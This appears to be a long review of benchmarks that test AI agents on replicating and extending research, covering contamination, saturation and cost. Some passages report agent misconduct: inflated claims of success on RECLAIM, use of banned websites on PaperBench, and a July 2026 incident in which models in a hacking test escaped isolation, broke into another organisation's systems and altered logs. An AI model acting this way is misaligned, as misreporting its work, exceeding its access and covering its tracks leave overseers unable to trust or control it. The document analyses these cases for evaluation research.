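Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main test, at 21.0%, and o1 scored 13.2%. Most models stopped early, either claiming to have finished or giving up on a problem. When the researchers removed the option to stop and told models to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%, so the order of the two models depended on the harness. The highest score on the full set of 20 papers is 26.0%, for o1 with 36 hours per paper.

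Eight people with a PhD in machine learning, or studying for one, also tried some of the papers. On three papers, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. This comparison favours the people, because it uses the best of three human attempts and the average of o1's runs. Human baselines often have this problem. For example, the 32-hour human score on RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of automated research.

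All of these models are long out of date. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a rerun of PaperBench with newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The judge in the rerun was GPT-4o mini, which agreed with only 63% of the human grades in Starace and colleagues' test, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2025.

### FIRE-Bench: rediscovering a finding from the question

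PaperBench gives the agent the experiments to run and the results they should show. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) withholds both. It has 30 tasks built from papers about the behaviour of language models and ten from papers on computer vision and neural networks.

To turn a paper into a question, GPT-5 Pro arranges the paper as a tree, with the overall research question at the top, narrower questions below it and single experiments at the bottom. The researchers pick the experiment behind one of the paper's main figures or tables and use the question one level above it. The agent receives this question, the datasets and the evaluation criteria, but has to design the experiment itself.

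One task, taken from the well-known study *Lost in the Middle*, is to determine how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long input. The study found that accuracy is highest when the relevant document is at the start or end, and lowest when it is in the middle.

GPT-5.2 scores an agent by splitting the agent's written conclusion and the published finding into single claims and matching them. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match, and recall is the share of the published claims that the agent found. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, if an agent concludes that accuracy is high at the start and falls steadily towards the end, one of its two claims matches one of the three published claims. Its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/3, so its F1 score is 40%.

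In tests mostly from August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the 30 main tasks, with 46.7%. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9%. On the other ten tasks, the three agents tested averaged between 13% and 30%.

Results also varied widely between runs. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

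On the project's website, Wang and colleagues attribute 73.6% of errors to planning and 3.0% to writing code. One task asks whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for some racial groups. The original researchers removed all signs of race from each patient's notes, then added one label at a time. The agents skipped the removal step, so the notes they used still contained clues about race. No agent averaged above 34.2% on this task.

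### What open web access does to the result

FIRE-Bench agents had unrestricted web access, and the source papers are online. Wang and colleagues inspected the agents' logs and saw no attempts to find the papers. They did not repeat the test with the papers blocked, so nobody knows whether access changed the scores. PaperBench gives some indication of how often agents look. In 10 of 646 runs, agents used websites that its rules banned.

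An agent might also remember a finding, since 18 of the 30 main papers appeared before GPT-5's knowledge cutoff. Wang and colleagues found that agents did not do consistently better on older papers than on newer ones of similar difficulty, but some of the groups they compared had only one or two tasks.

They also argue that an agent that knows the paper still has to write code, run it and draw a conclusion from the output. But the score depends only on the conclusion, so an agent could run a poor experiment, state a remembered or guessed finding, and still get full marks. A control like BioStudyBench's, in which agents answer without running anything, would show how well they can score without experiments.

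*TruthInsightBench* (2026) avoids this problem by giving 80% of the score for the quality of the evidence behind the agent's two best findings. A well-supported new finding can score as highly as the published one, which itself scores poorly if the agent gives no evidence for it. However, judging evidence is harder for the grader than matching claims.

### ResearchGym: beating the baseline

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) give agents the more open task of inventing a better method. They started with 1,387 prominent papers from four 2025 conferences, chosen because they probably appeared after the knowledge cutoffs of leading models. GPT-5 read each paper, and a filter removed those without public code and data or with experiments that needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. People then chose five of the remaining 90. The five tasks cover continual learning,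 text about materials, image search, time series and reinforcement learning.

For each task, the researchers deleted the paper's own method from its code repository and kept the data, the evaluation program and the older baseline methods. They temporarily restored the method to confirm that it still produced roughly the published scores, and checked that the cleaned repository contained no hints. Agents could search the web, but only for pages from before October 2024, and the researchers blocked 160 addresses related to the papers.

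The paper's evaluation program scores the agent's method, so no one has to judge how good the idea looks. Such judgements can be misleading. On MLRC-Bench, another test of new methods, novelty ratings had almost no correlation (−0.06) with measured improvement, according to Zhang and colleagues' survey.

ResearchGym reports an agent's score as a fraction of the original paper's score, which can make a failure look like a near success. In the continual-learning task, a model must learn new categories of images without forgetting old ones. The paper's method is 88.0% accurate, the best baseline 86.8% and the agent's best attempt 80.4%. The agent reached 91% of the paper's accuracy, but it would have reached almost 99% by submitting the baseline unchanged. How often agents beat the baseline is therefore more informative.

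An agent using GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 in model fees per attempt. It beat the baseline in one of the 15 attempts, on the time-series task. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement there, which is the average of a 31% gain on one measure and an 8% loss on the other. On average, the agent completed 26.5% of the smaller experiments in each task. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

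Some failures came from poor supervision of experiments. In one run, the agent started three training jobs, assumed from their empty logs that they had failed, and cancelled them after 52 minutes. In others, it kept waiting for jobs that had already crashed or stalled. The agents also explored few ideas. In more than 20 runs of the continual-learning task, every method was a variation on the same recipe, usually under a new name.

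To test whether ideas were the main obstacle, the researchers told the agent the core idea of each paper's method, but it still failed to beat the baselines. In the reinforcement-learning task, it described the idea correctly, but the part of its program meant to generate extra training data never produced any. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out the work is a bigger obstacle than having the idea. The evidence is limited because they did only one hinted run per task. Ideas evidently mattered on the materials task, where the hint raised the agent's score from at most 49% of the paper's to 83%.

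In FIRE-Bench, by contrast, most errors came from planning, probably because the tasks are different. Most FIRE-Bench studies involve sending questions to an existing language model, which takes little code, while ResearchGym requires training models for hours. In FIRE-Bench's neural-network tasks, which need more computing, failures also shifted towards coding and running the experiments.

### Why these sets are small and slow to refresh

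Experimental tasks cost more to make than ArXivMath's questions and much more to run. One attempt by o1 at all 20 PaperBench papers cost about $8,000 in model fees, plus $1,320 for grading. A cheaper version of PaperBench checks the code without running it, but o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48. Researchers still use the cheaper version; *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, used a small subset of it and limited agents to one hour.

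Costs can be far lower when the experiments are small. In FIRE-Bench, agents averaged under $1 in model fees per task. Its makers have prepared another 60 papers and plan regular additions. In March 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the original four agents.

Rubrics are another bottleneck. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write and required help from one of the paper's authors. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the rubrics instead. They created 310 tasks, each with its own rubric, by hiding individual figures in 100 papers. Agents had an hour to recreate each figure, and GPT-5.5 graded the attempts.

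Falck and colleagues used these grades to train a model called Faraday, which directs GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from fields outside its training. But the same judge graded both the training and the test, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce work that this judge grades highly. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, but the reported comparison covers attempts where the judge had already favoured it, so it doesn't show how often experts would disagree with the judge on other attempts.

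ResearchGym can't use a paper without a public repository, and a benchmark that keeps only papers with working code will make replication look easier than it is. Even people often fail to replicate papers without the original code, and one long-running effort succeeded with 162 of 255. Ding and colleagues found a similar gap in automated research, where 83% of 24 systems had public code but only 38% released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run.

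Training the same model twice can also give different results if the random seed or hardware changes. So an agent may do everything correctly and still miss the published number, and a benchmark maker may have to repeat the experiment several times to learn how much variation is normal.

### RECLAIM: a replication test designed for yearly updates

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) addresses several of these problems. The benchmark contains 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and the process is designed to be repeated every year. A model reads the papers, and people check the final selection.

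Each task has one number to reproduce, so it doesn't need a long rubric. The number comes from the experiment that takes the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim. For a paper on adapting image models, for example, the target is 79.42% accuracy on one set of satellite images. The benchmark also includes papers without code, and groups its tasks by what the authors released.

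| What the authors released | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code but no trained model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

The groups are small, so DeepSeek's drop from 41% to 27% could be chance, but its drop to 12% on papers without code is probably real.

Claude Sonnet 5, the judge, grades each run from its logs and output files and treats the agent's report as unproven, because agents' reports of their success are unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, but the judge confirmed ten of its runs. For DeepSeek, the judge counted 27 reproductions, more than the 19 it had reported. The judge's verdicts agreed with those of human graders with an F1 score of 82%.

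Unsuccessful runs used an average of 29% of their allotted computing time, so a lack of time doesn't explain most failures. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write a method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76 runs, the agent carried out a faithful experiment but got a result outside the accepted range. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions for comparison, so they can't tell which of these results were due to agents' mistakes and which were due to noise.

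The average run cost $12.21, far less than on PaperBench, but the team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the expense. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the best agents of 2026 would perform. All four models tested are newer than the papers and may have trained on the authors' code. Yearly updates keep the research recent but don't ensure that the papers are newer than the models.

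The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge was much larger, with about 2,200 papers. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, its organisers also told their model judge not to trust agents' claims of success, and rechecked every case where an agent claimed to have refuted a paper.

### Beating human-built systems in late 2026

GPT-5's single success on ResearchGym is a poor guide to how well current agents perform. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites one public leaderboard where Claude Opus 4.8 scores 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%.

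*Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) gave four agents published baselines for 20 scientific benchmarks. All four improved on the baselines on average, with average gains ranging from 4.4% for GPT-5.4 to 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of Opus's average gain came from two benchmarks, where it improved by 64.4% and 46.4%. The researchers reran the whole process when Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to save a usable model, whereas ResearchGym counted such failures.

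The scoring method can also affect how good an agent looks. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes AIRS-Bench, which takes 20 tasks from papers with the best published results and gives agents no baseline code. The benchmark places each score on a scale from the worst agent's result to the published best. Adding a very weak agent to the comparison could therefore raise every other agent's score.

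*Singularity-Bench* (November 2026) tests agents on building parts of an AI agent, such as the training process, the software that runs the trained model and the coding harness. It compares the results with human-built systems on the same hardware. Between one and four of the 11 agents tested beat the human-built system on each of five tasks, and three roughly matched it on the sixth, post-training.

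The lead varies greatly between tasks. In mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.319 and the human-built system 0.175. In the coding task, Opus 5.5's harness scored 0.468 and Claude Code 0.438, only because Opus's harness fixed three of six bugs instead of two. Most agents were much weaker than Opus 5.5, and six of the 11 programs for running a trained model scored zero.

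## Does refreshing prevent contamination, and how often is it needed?

Refreshing a benchmark prevents the simplest kind of contamination, because a model can't memorise a paper that appeared after its training ended. It doesn't stop a model from finding the answer online during the test, or a developer from training on older questions made in the same way. Comparisons of models' scores on work from before and after their knowledge cutoffs mostly show small or inconsistent differences, but few of these comparisons can separate the effect of a leak from that of a change in difficulty. Some developers now train on data as recent as a few months before a test, so a benchmark needs new questions every three or four months to stay newer than the training data.

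### Scores before and after the cutoff

If leaked answers were raising scores, models should do better on papers published before their training cutoff than on later ones. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested this with 30 neuroscience papers. An agent proposes a question and an experiment, receives the published result, and writes its conclusions after several rounds. In *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025), models read genetics papers and classify the evidence that a gene variant causes disease, and expert panels supply the reference answers. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (Siu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked six open models which drug targets would enter their first clinical trial for a given disease in a given year.

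The table sets their results beside those from four benchmarks described earlier.

| Benchmark or study | Change on work from after the cutoff |
|---|---|
| RealMath | Three older models did better on newer papers |
| MathArena | Scores almost always consistent |
| InquiTree | Four of five models did worse |
| CGBench | Precision fell for three models, but recall rose for one |
| Proof of Time | Mixed |
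| PreScience | Almost none |
| Drug targets | Almost none |

In RealMath, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on papers from 2022 and 2025. The models did better on the 2025 papers, whereas a leak would have raised scores on the older ones. The researchers doubt that mathematics became much easier in three years. They attribute the result to developers gathering much of their mathematical training data shortly before the cutoff, so that the models know recent topics better.

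MathArena's finding is reassuring but vague, because Dekoninck and colleagues give no figures. They also group the editions by whether they came out before or after each model's release date, instead of its training cutoff. An edition from the month before a release will often be newer than the model's training data, so many of these comparisons may be between two editions that the model could not have seen. Scores would then be consistent even if training on an edition would have raised them a lot.

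Cui interprets the drop in InquiTree as a sign that models depend on familiar science and struggle with new problems. But 30 papers are very few to divide into two groups. For example, Cui lists a September 2025 cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its newer group can contain only papers from the last months of that year. DeepSeek-R1, the only model that didn't drop, also has no obvious reason to be better at new science than the other four.

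The CGBench samples are even smaller. Judging by the standard errors, only about 15 cases date from after November 2024. GPT-4o's precision fell from 39.3% on earlier cases to 26.7% on these, and o4-mini's fell from 43.1% to 28.0%. The drops are about one standard error for GPT-4o and one and a half for o4-mini, so chance could explain both. o4-mini's recall rose from 48.7% to 60.0%.

The dates in CGBench also refer to when experts gave their verdicts, which can be years after a paper is published. The paper may therefore be in a model's training data even if the verdict is not.

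The drug-target study is much larger, with 6,394 real first trials and ten wrong candidates for each. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a target that entered a trial above one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The six models scored between 0.73 and 0.77 on trials from before their cutoffs and between 0.72 and 0.77 on later ones. The average change was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.021), so memory of particular trials can account for only a small part of these models' success. The models are fairly small and answered yes or no without reasoning first, so the result may not apply to stronger ones.

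### Telling memory from difficulty

If a model scores lower on questions from after its training cutoff, it may have memorized answers to the older questions, or the newer questions may be harder. Similar scores don't rule out contamination, because easier newer questions could offset the effect of memorized answers on the older ones.

In an earlier version of Siu and colleagues' study, models did worse on more recent years, which looked like the effect of a cutoff. But a simple count of each target's past trials, which involves no language model, also did worse. When choosing the incorrect candidates, the researchers had left out any target that later entered a trial for any disease, which made the questions from earlier years easier. After they fixed this rule, the models' performance declined no faster than the count's.

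That count is a useful control because it has no training data for the questions to leak into. If its score falls along with the models' scores, the questions have probably become harder. In the corrected study, the models' change relative to the count was +0.016, with an interval from −0.024 to +0.056. Human results can serve the same purpose, and Balunovic and colleagues used them this way when they compared two years of the AIME competition.

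Another design uses two models, one whose cutoff falls between two sets of papers and one whose cutoff is later than both.

| | Older papers | Newer papers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Model B | 65% | 62% | −3 points |

Both sets are old for model B, so its three-point drop suggests that the newer questions are slightly harder. The other seven points of model A's drop would then be due to memory. This assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models equally, which is more plausible for models of similar strength.

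The models tested in InquiTree have training cutoffs from June 2024 to September 2025, so Cui could have made this comparison with papers from early 2025, although 30 papers would give a very rough answer. LiveCodeBench's evidence of contamination in DeepSeek was convincing for a similar reason. The model's scores fell sharply on newer problems from one of two websites but not the other.

The most direct test is to train two copies of a model, one with the test questions and one without. Nobody outside a large company can afford this for a leading model. A cheaper check is to remove the material the model is supposed to need. Queen and colleagues replaced each genetics paper with its identification number in the PubMed index. GPT-4o's precision on the broadest question, whether the evidence pointed towards harm or harmlessness, fell only from 86.1% to 84.1%. On the most detailed classification,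 it fell from 38.3% to 15.2%. Models can evidently classify many gene variants as harmful or harmless from their training data, but they need the paper to identify exactly what kind of evidence it contains.

### Leaks that a late date doesn't stop

A paper's official date can be much later than its first appearance. Many journal articles circulate as preprints for months before publication, so BioStudyBench's makers dropped 95 candidate studies. Companies may also announce a drug trial long before it starts. Siu and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the first year after each model's cutoff, and still found no significant drop.

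A model can also infer a new result from earlier work, as GPT-6 Sol did with most of the medical findings in BioStudyBench's candidate pool. As with a leak, a correct answer then doesn't show that the model can do the research, because it didn't need to.

A model's stated cutoff may be wrong. Cui warns that developers often don't say what data they used in the later stages of training, and that some of this data may be newer than the cutoff. A company can also update a model on its own servers without announcing it. Siu and colleagues avoided this by using models whose weights anyone can download, but four of their six cutoffs were still approximate.

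Angulo and colleagues sort these problems into five types of contamination, according to which remedy each type survives. The last column of the table shows how using papers from after the cutoff affects each type.

| Type | What reaches the model | Does a late date stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, even if paraphrased or translated | Yes, until developers train on the new edition |
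| Derivative | The document behind the question | Yes, if no earlier version was public |
| Temporal | Later knowledge of how something turned out | Yes, if the stated cutoff is right |
| Distributional | Many other questions of the same pattern | No |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | No |

For distributional contamination, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing harmless changes, such as new names or numbers, before the test and reporting scores on both the original and changed questions. This is easy with EternalMath because a program calculates each new answer. It is harder with a typical ArXivMath question because changing a number may produce a problem that nobody has solved.

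The categories are clearly defined but hard to apply. Two outside coders used them to assess what 41 documents disclosed about their evaluations. Their median agreement was 0.21 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) for the 29 documents in the main comparison. A single coder who repeated the work reached 0.84 agreement with their own earlier coding. The two coders' disagreements were mostly about whether a category applied. The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to rate benchmarks. No document in the audit addressed all five types.

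### Answers found during the test

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents find test answers online. The researchers ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six public medical benchmarks, none of them refreshed, and recorded every search and page visit. A language model then checked whether each page contained the answer.

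The agent found the answer to 507 of the 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, an older set based on Indian medical entrance exams. It got 97.5% right when it found the answer but no other passage matching the question, compared with 84.4% when it found only pages related to the benchmark. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, the leaks added about three points to the agent's overall score. Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by at most 4% on any of the six sets.

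Those figures are smaller than one might expect, partly because the agent could already answer most of the questions. Web search also has legitimate benefits. It raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%, and leaked answers probably explain only about a fifth of that gain. Leaked answers could inflate scores much more on a test of new research, where a model that can't solve a problem could copy the answer from the source paper.

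Other agents may find leaks more often. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another benchmark, MedQA. The automatic check also missed about a sixth of the leaks that people found in one dataset, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher.

Testers sometimes include the answer in the evidence they give a model. In one part of the drug-target study, models received evidence from the newest version of a biomedical database, and Gemma 2 9B's AUROC on later trials rose from 0.72 to 0.94. For most of the correct targets, the evidence included a record of the trial the model was supposed to predict. With evidence from before the prediction date, its AUROC was 0.73.

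Cutting off the internet, as MathArena does, removes most of these routes, but it may not be enough for very capable agents. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into another organisation's systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, and accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. The models also altered the logs, so a reviewer relying on them could have missed the breach.

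### Why checking afterwards is unreliable

A benchmark maker could instead test a finished model for signs that it has seen the questions, such as unusual confidence in their exact wording or an ability to complete a question from its opening. These tests often fail. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) cites a study of 25 models in which 201 of 335 checks gave the right result.

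Shihab and colleagues explain why a negative result can be worthless. The power of a check depends on three things: the share of questions that the model has seen, the number of questions, and the strength of the trace that seeing a question leaves. They measure the last of these, e, as the difference between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. With m questions and a 5% rate of false alarms, the smallest share that a check will detect 80% of the time is roughly

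2.49 / (e × √m)

If e is 0.5, the check becomes reliable only when the model has seen about 70% of the questions in a set of 50, 40% in a set of 157, or 16% in a set of 1,000. One month's edition of ArXivMath is therefore too small for this kind of check unless the trace is very strong.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the auditor knows how the model behaves on comparable questions it has definitely seen and on others it definitely hasn't. Auditors can rarely know this about a commercial model. The formula is also an approximation, and the sample sizes it recommended were unreliable in all nine cases that passed the researchers' validity checks.

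A developer who trains on test questions is also harder to catch if the questions have been paraphrased. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on 200 questions from an old reading test, with four copies of each, and found that exact copies left the clearest trace and paraphrases left a weaker one.

Positive results from contamination tests can be much more convincing than negative ones. OpenAI showed contamination on SWE-bench Verified without a subtle statistical test, by getting models to reproduce the original fixes. But a model may have learned from an answer even if it can't recite it.

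### Training on older questions from the same pipeline

A developer can prepare for a refreshed benchmark without seeing its future questions. The methods for generating questions from papers are usually public, so anyone can run them on old papers and train a model on the resulting questions.

Dekoninck and colleagues tried this with their own software and produced almost 6,000 questions. They had a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, write answers, and trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B on them. On questions from April and May 2026, the small model improved by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv.

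The first gain is tiny. Each edition had about 30 questions at the time, so 2.8 points across two editions is about two questions. The second gain may have come from the model getting better at judging mathematics, or from it learning how Gemini's altered statements tend to differ from real theorems. Only learning those differences would be contamination, because the score would then overstate the model's ability. Testing the trained model on false statements written by people would help show which happened.

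Zhang and colleagues found no gain when they trained GPT-4o mini on 500 RealMath questions and tested it on the other 133. They conclude that the model lacked mathematical skills it couldn't pick up from simple training. But the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, because a score of about 12.5% on 133 questions has a standard error of nearly three percentage points.

Neither experiment shows what a large company could achieve with a leading model and far more data. The risk is greatest when a benchmark has a regular flaw, because a model that learns to exploit it can do the same on new questions that share the flaw. In LiveMathematicianBench, for example, a special option was always right when it appeared.

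### When a model helped write the source paper

By August 2026, a quarter of new mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged the use of AI. The AI may only have helped with the writing, but in some papers a model will have found the result. A new question based on such a paper can still favour that model, because it has already solved the problem. Related models from the same company may benefit too. If a developer trains on its users' conversations, the solution could enter the training data before the paper appears.

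MathArena no longer excludes such papers. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results, but argue that the effect is small because, across 28 models, scores on ArXivMath have a correlation of 0.95 with scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose questions come from human experts.

The correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 28 models differ so much in ability that almost any two good mathematics tests would rank the weakest and strongest of them in the same order. One company's models could gain a few points and the correlation could still be that high. A better check would be to group the questions by whether the source paper acknowledges AI, and by which model it names, and then compare each model's scores across the groups.

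### When an edition expires

An edition expires for a model when that model's training data extends past the date of the source papers, but it can stay valid for other models for much longer. The table uses the cutoffs and release dates that Cui lists for the models in InquiTree.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | June 2024 | April 2025 | 10 months |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 months |
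| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | January 2025 | 6 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | June 2025 | 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | September 2025 | under 1 month |

The last row may be a mistake, since Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live team lists the model's cutoff as July 2025. Either way, the gap was much shorter than for the others. The latest cutoff in BioStudyBench's tests, reported in October 2026, was June.

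MathArena retires each edition of ArXivMath after three months, regardless of models' training cutoffs. This rule is simple and works even when companies don't publish the cutoffs. It is stricter than necessary for a model released six to ten months after its cutoff, because training would have ended before the oldest active edition appeared. But a model released only two months after its cutoff might have trained on the oldest of the three active editions, so for that model the rule is too lenient. A leaderboard could address this by marking scores on any edition older than the model's cutoff.

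A new edition every three or four months would therefore be enough for most current models, provided testers use each one promptly. ArXivLean already works this way. RECLAIM shows that a yearly schedule is too slow, since all four models in its first test were newer than the papers. With monthly editions, a fresh one is nearly always available when a company releases a model.

Keeping to any schedule costs money. MathArena skipped its July 2026 edition because it couldn't afford to create it and evaluate models on it. Evaluation must account for most of the expense, since writing an edition costs about $100 in model fees. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate the average cost per problem at $1.07 for GPT-6.1 Sol, $3.92 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $11.49 for Gemini 4 Argon. Adding Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 brings the total to about $21 per problem, so running all five models once on 50 questions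 would cost roughly $1,000, ten times as much as writing the questions.

### Fresh questions or precise scores

Frequent editions tend to be small, which makes their scores imprecise. For a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly, the standard error is 5.7 points with 50 questions, about the size of one ArXivMath edition, and 3.2 points with the 157 questions that were active in October 2026. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so a score of 80% on a 50-question edition is consistent with a true ability of roughly 70% to 90%.

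Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 400 questions, or eight monthly editions of 50 questions. Reducing it to 1 point takes 1,600 questions and nearly three years. By then, most of the questions would be older than the newest models' training cutoffs. As with SWE-rebench, running a model several times on the same questions reduces the error only a little.

Comparing two models is even harder. If both score about 80% on the 157 questions and their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so a lead has to reach about 9 points to be distinguishable from chance. In practice, models often fail the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

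A benchmark maker can get more questions from the same months by using more papers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that RealMath's software can produce over 70 questions a month. Accepting a larger share of papers would also help, but it would probably let in more easy or faulty questions. Another option is to score each model on all questions newer than its training cutoff, as LiveCodeBench does. Models with early cutoffs then have long tests with precise scores, but a fair comparison between two models can use only the questions that are new to both. Statistical methods for linking scores across editions can recover some of the lost precision.

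### Expired and saturated are different things

A benchmark made of new questions can still be too easy. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.5% of the August 2026 ArXivMath questions correctly, although they came from that month's papers. An old edition can also remain too hard for every model even after its answers have spread online. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind removes those whose answers have spread, but it doesn't prevent saturation if models have become better at that kind of question. MathArena therefore had to change how it chooses papers as well as which papers it uses.

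Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 widely used text benchmarks. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best models and divide it by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is

exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to separate, and near 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

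The exact count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. Unusually, they use the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 86%, the index is 0.86 (high) with a sample size of 20, but 0.05 (low) with the full 400. When the researchers used full test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five categories. The benchmarks' order changed much less, so the study is more reliable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

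Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but that difference alone isn't statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that expert curation prolongs a benchmark's useful life, but that keeping its questions private does not. Tests written or selected by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age. But the crowdsourced tests were older overall, and the researchers say age could still explain some of the difference. The finding about privacy rests on only four private benchmarks. It is still plausible, because hiding the questions prevents leaks but doesn't stop models from becoming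 good enough to answer them.

The study also recommends regular updates, but it recorded each benchmark's properties only once, so it couldn't measure whether updates help. Its advice to decide in advance when to revise or retire a test is easier to support. Benchmark makers can track the gap between the top models' scores to see when a new edition needs harder questions, and the models' training cutoffs to see when it needs newer ones.

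## Do these scores predict research usefulness better than competition scores?

Scores on problems from new papers probably predict a model's usefulness in research better than competition scores do, mainly because the leading models now all score close to 100% on competitions. But nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of score with how much the models help researchers. The closest substitute for that comparison is First Proof, in which experts grade AI proofs of unpublished results, and some models do much worse there than their ArXivMath scores suggest.

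### What a proper comparison would need

Answering this question directly requires three measurements for each of many models: a competition score, a score on problems from new research, and an independent measure of how much the model helps researchers produce correct new results. For the third, an experimenter could randomly assign models to mathematicians for several months and have referees count the correct results without knowing who had which model. The test whose scores correlate more strongly with that count would be the better predictor.

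A brief search in December 2026 found no study that measured models' scores on these benchmarks, their competition scores, and their usefulness in research. Even a well-run study could be inconclusive if it covered few models. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95, so the two kinds of score would need very different correlations with usefulness to show which predicts it better.

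*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, a randomised trial from 2024 covering about 31,000 preprints. The team emailed authors AI feedback on half of the preprints. In the next month, those authors posted 12.55% more revisions than the control group. The base rate was very low, so this amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers. The control group received no email, so a reminder about the paper might have prompted some of the extra revisions. More importantly, all the feedback came from the same system, so the trial can't link differences in usefulness to differences in test scores.

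METR's study of AI-written software fixes comes close to answering this question in another way. It compared five models' test results with maintainers' decisions, but it didn't include competition scores.

Most of the other evidence is researchers' own accounts. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one mathematician reports working faster and getting stronger results, while another missed some obvious observations because the AI hadn't suggested them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that a few mathematicians tried on their own research. Some made new discoveries with it, and others found it less effective.

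### Competition tests no longer separate the best models

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 97% on that year's AIME and HMMT competitions and 98% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Human graders had given Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, 47.0% on the same olympiad. Dekoninck and colleagues have retired all of MathArena's competition tests because of saturation and concerns about contamination. The retired tests include the 2025 Putnam and Miklós Schweitzer contests for university students, where the official juries graded the models' work.

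MathArena's research benchmarks still show large differences between models. Among the five models compared earlier, its combined score for the three active benchmarks ranges from 40.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 to 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The combined score includes estimates for questions that a model hasn't attempted. The estimate for o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, is 17.6%.

A benchmark needs a wide range of scores to predict research usefulness, but that range isn't enough. A chess tournament would also separate the models, without necessarily showing which are more useful for research. The AIME separated models well in 2024, so part of the advantage of research questions is that they are harder than competition questions. That advantage is already shrinking on ArXivMath, where GPT-6.1 Sol has scored above 90% on every edition since August.

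### What a correlation of 0.95 can show

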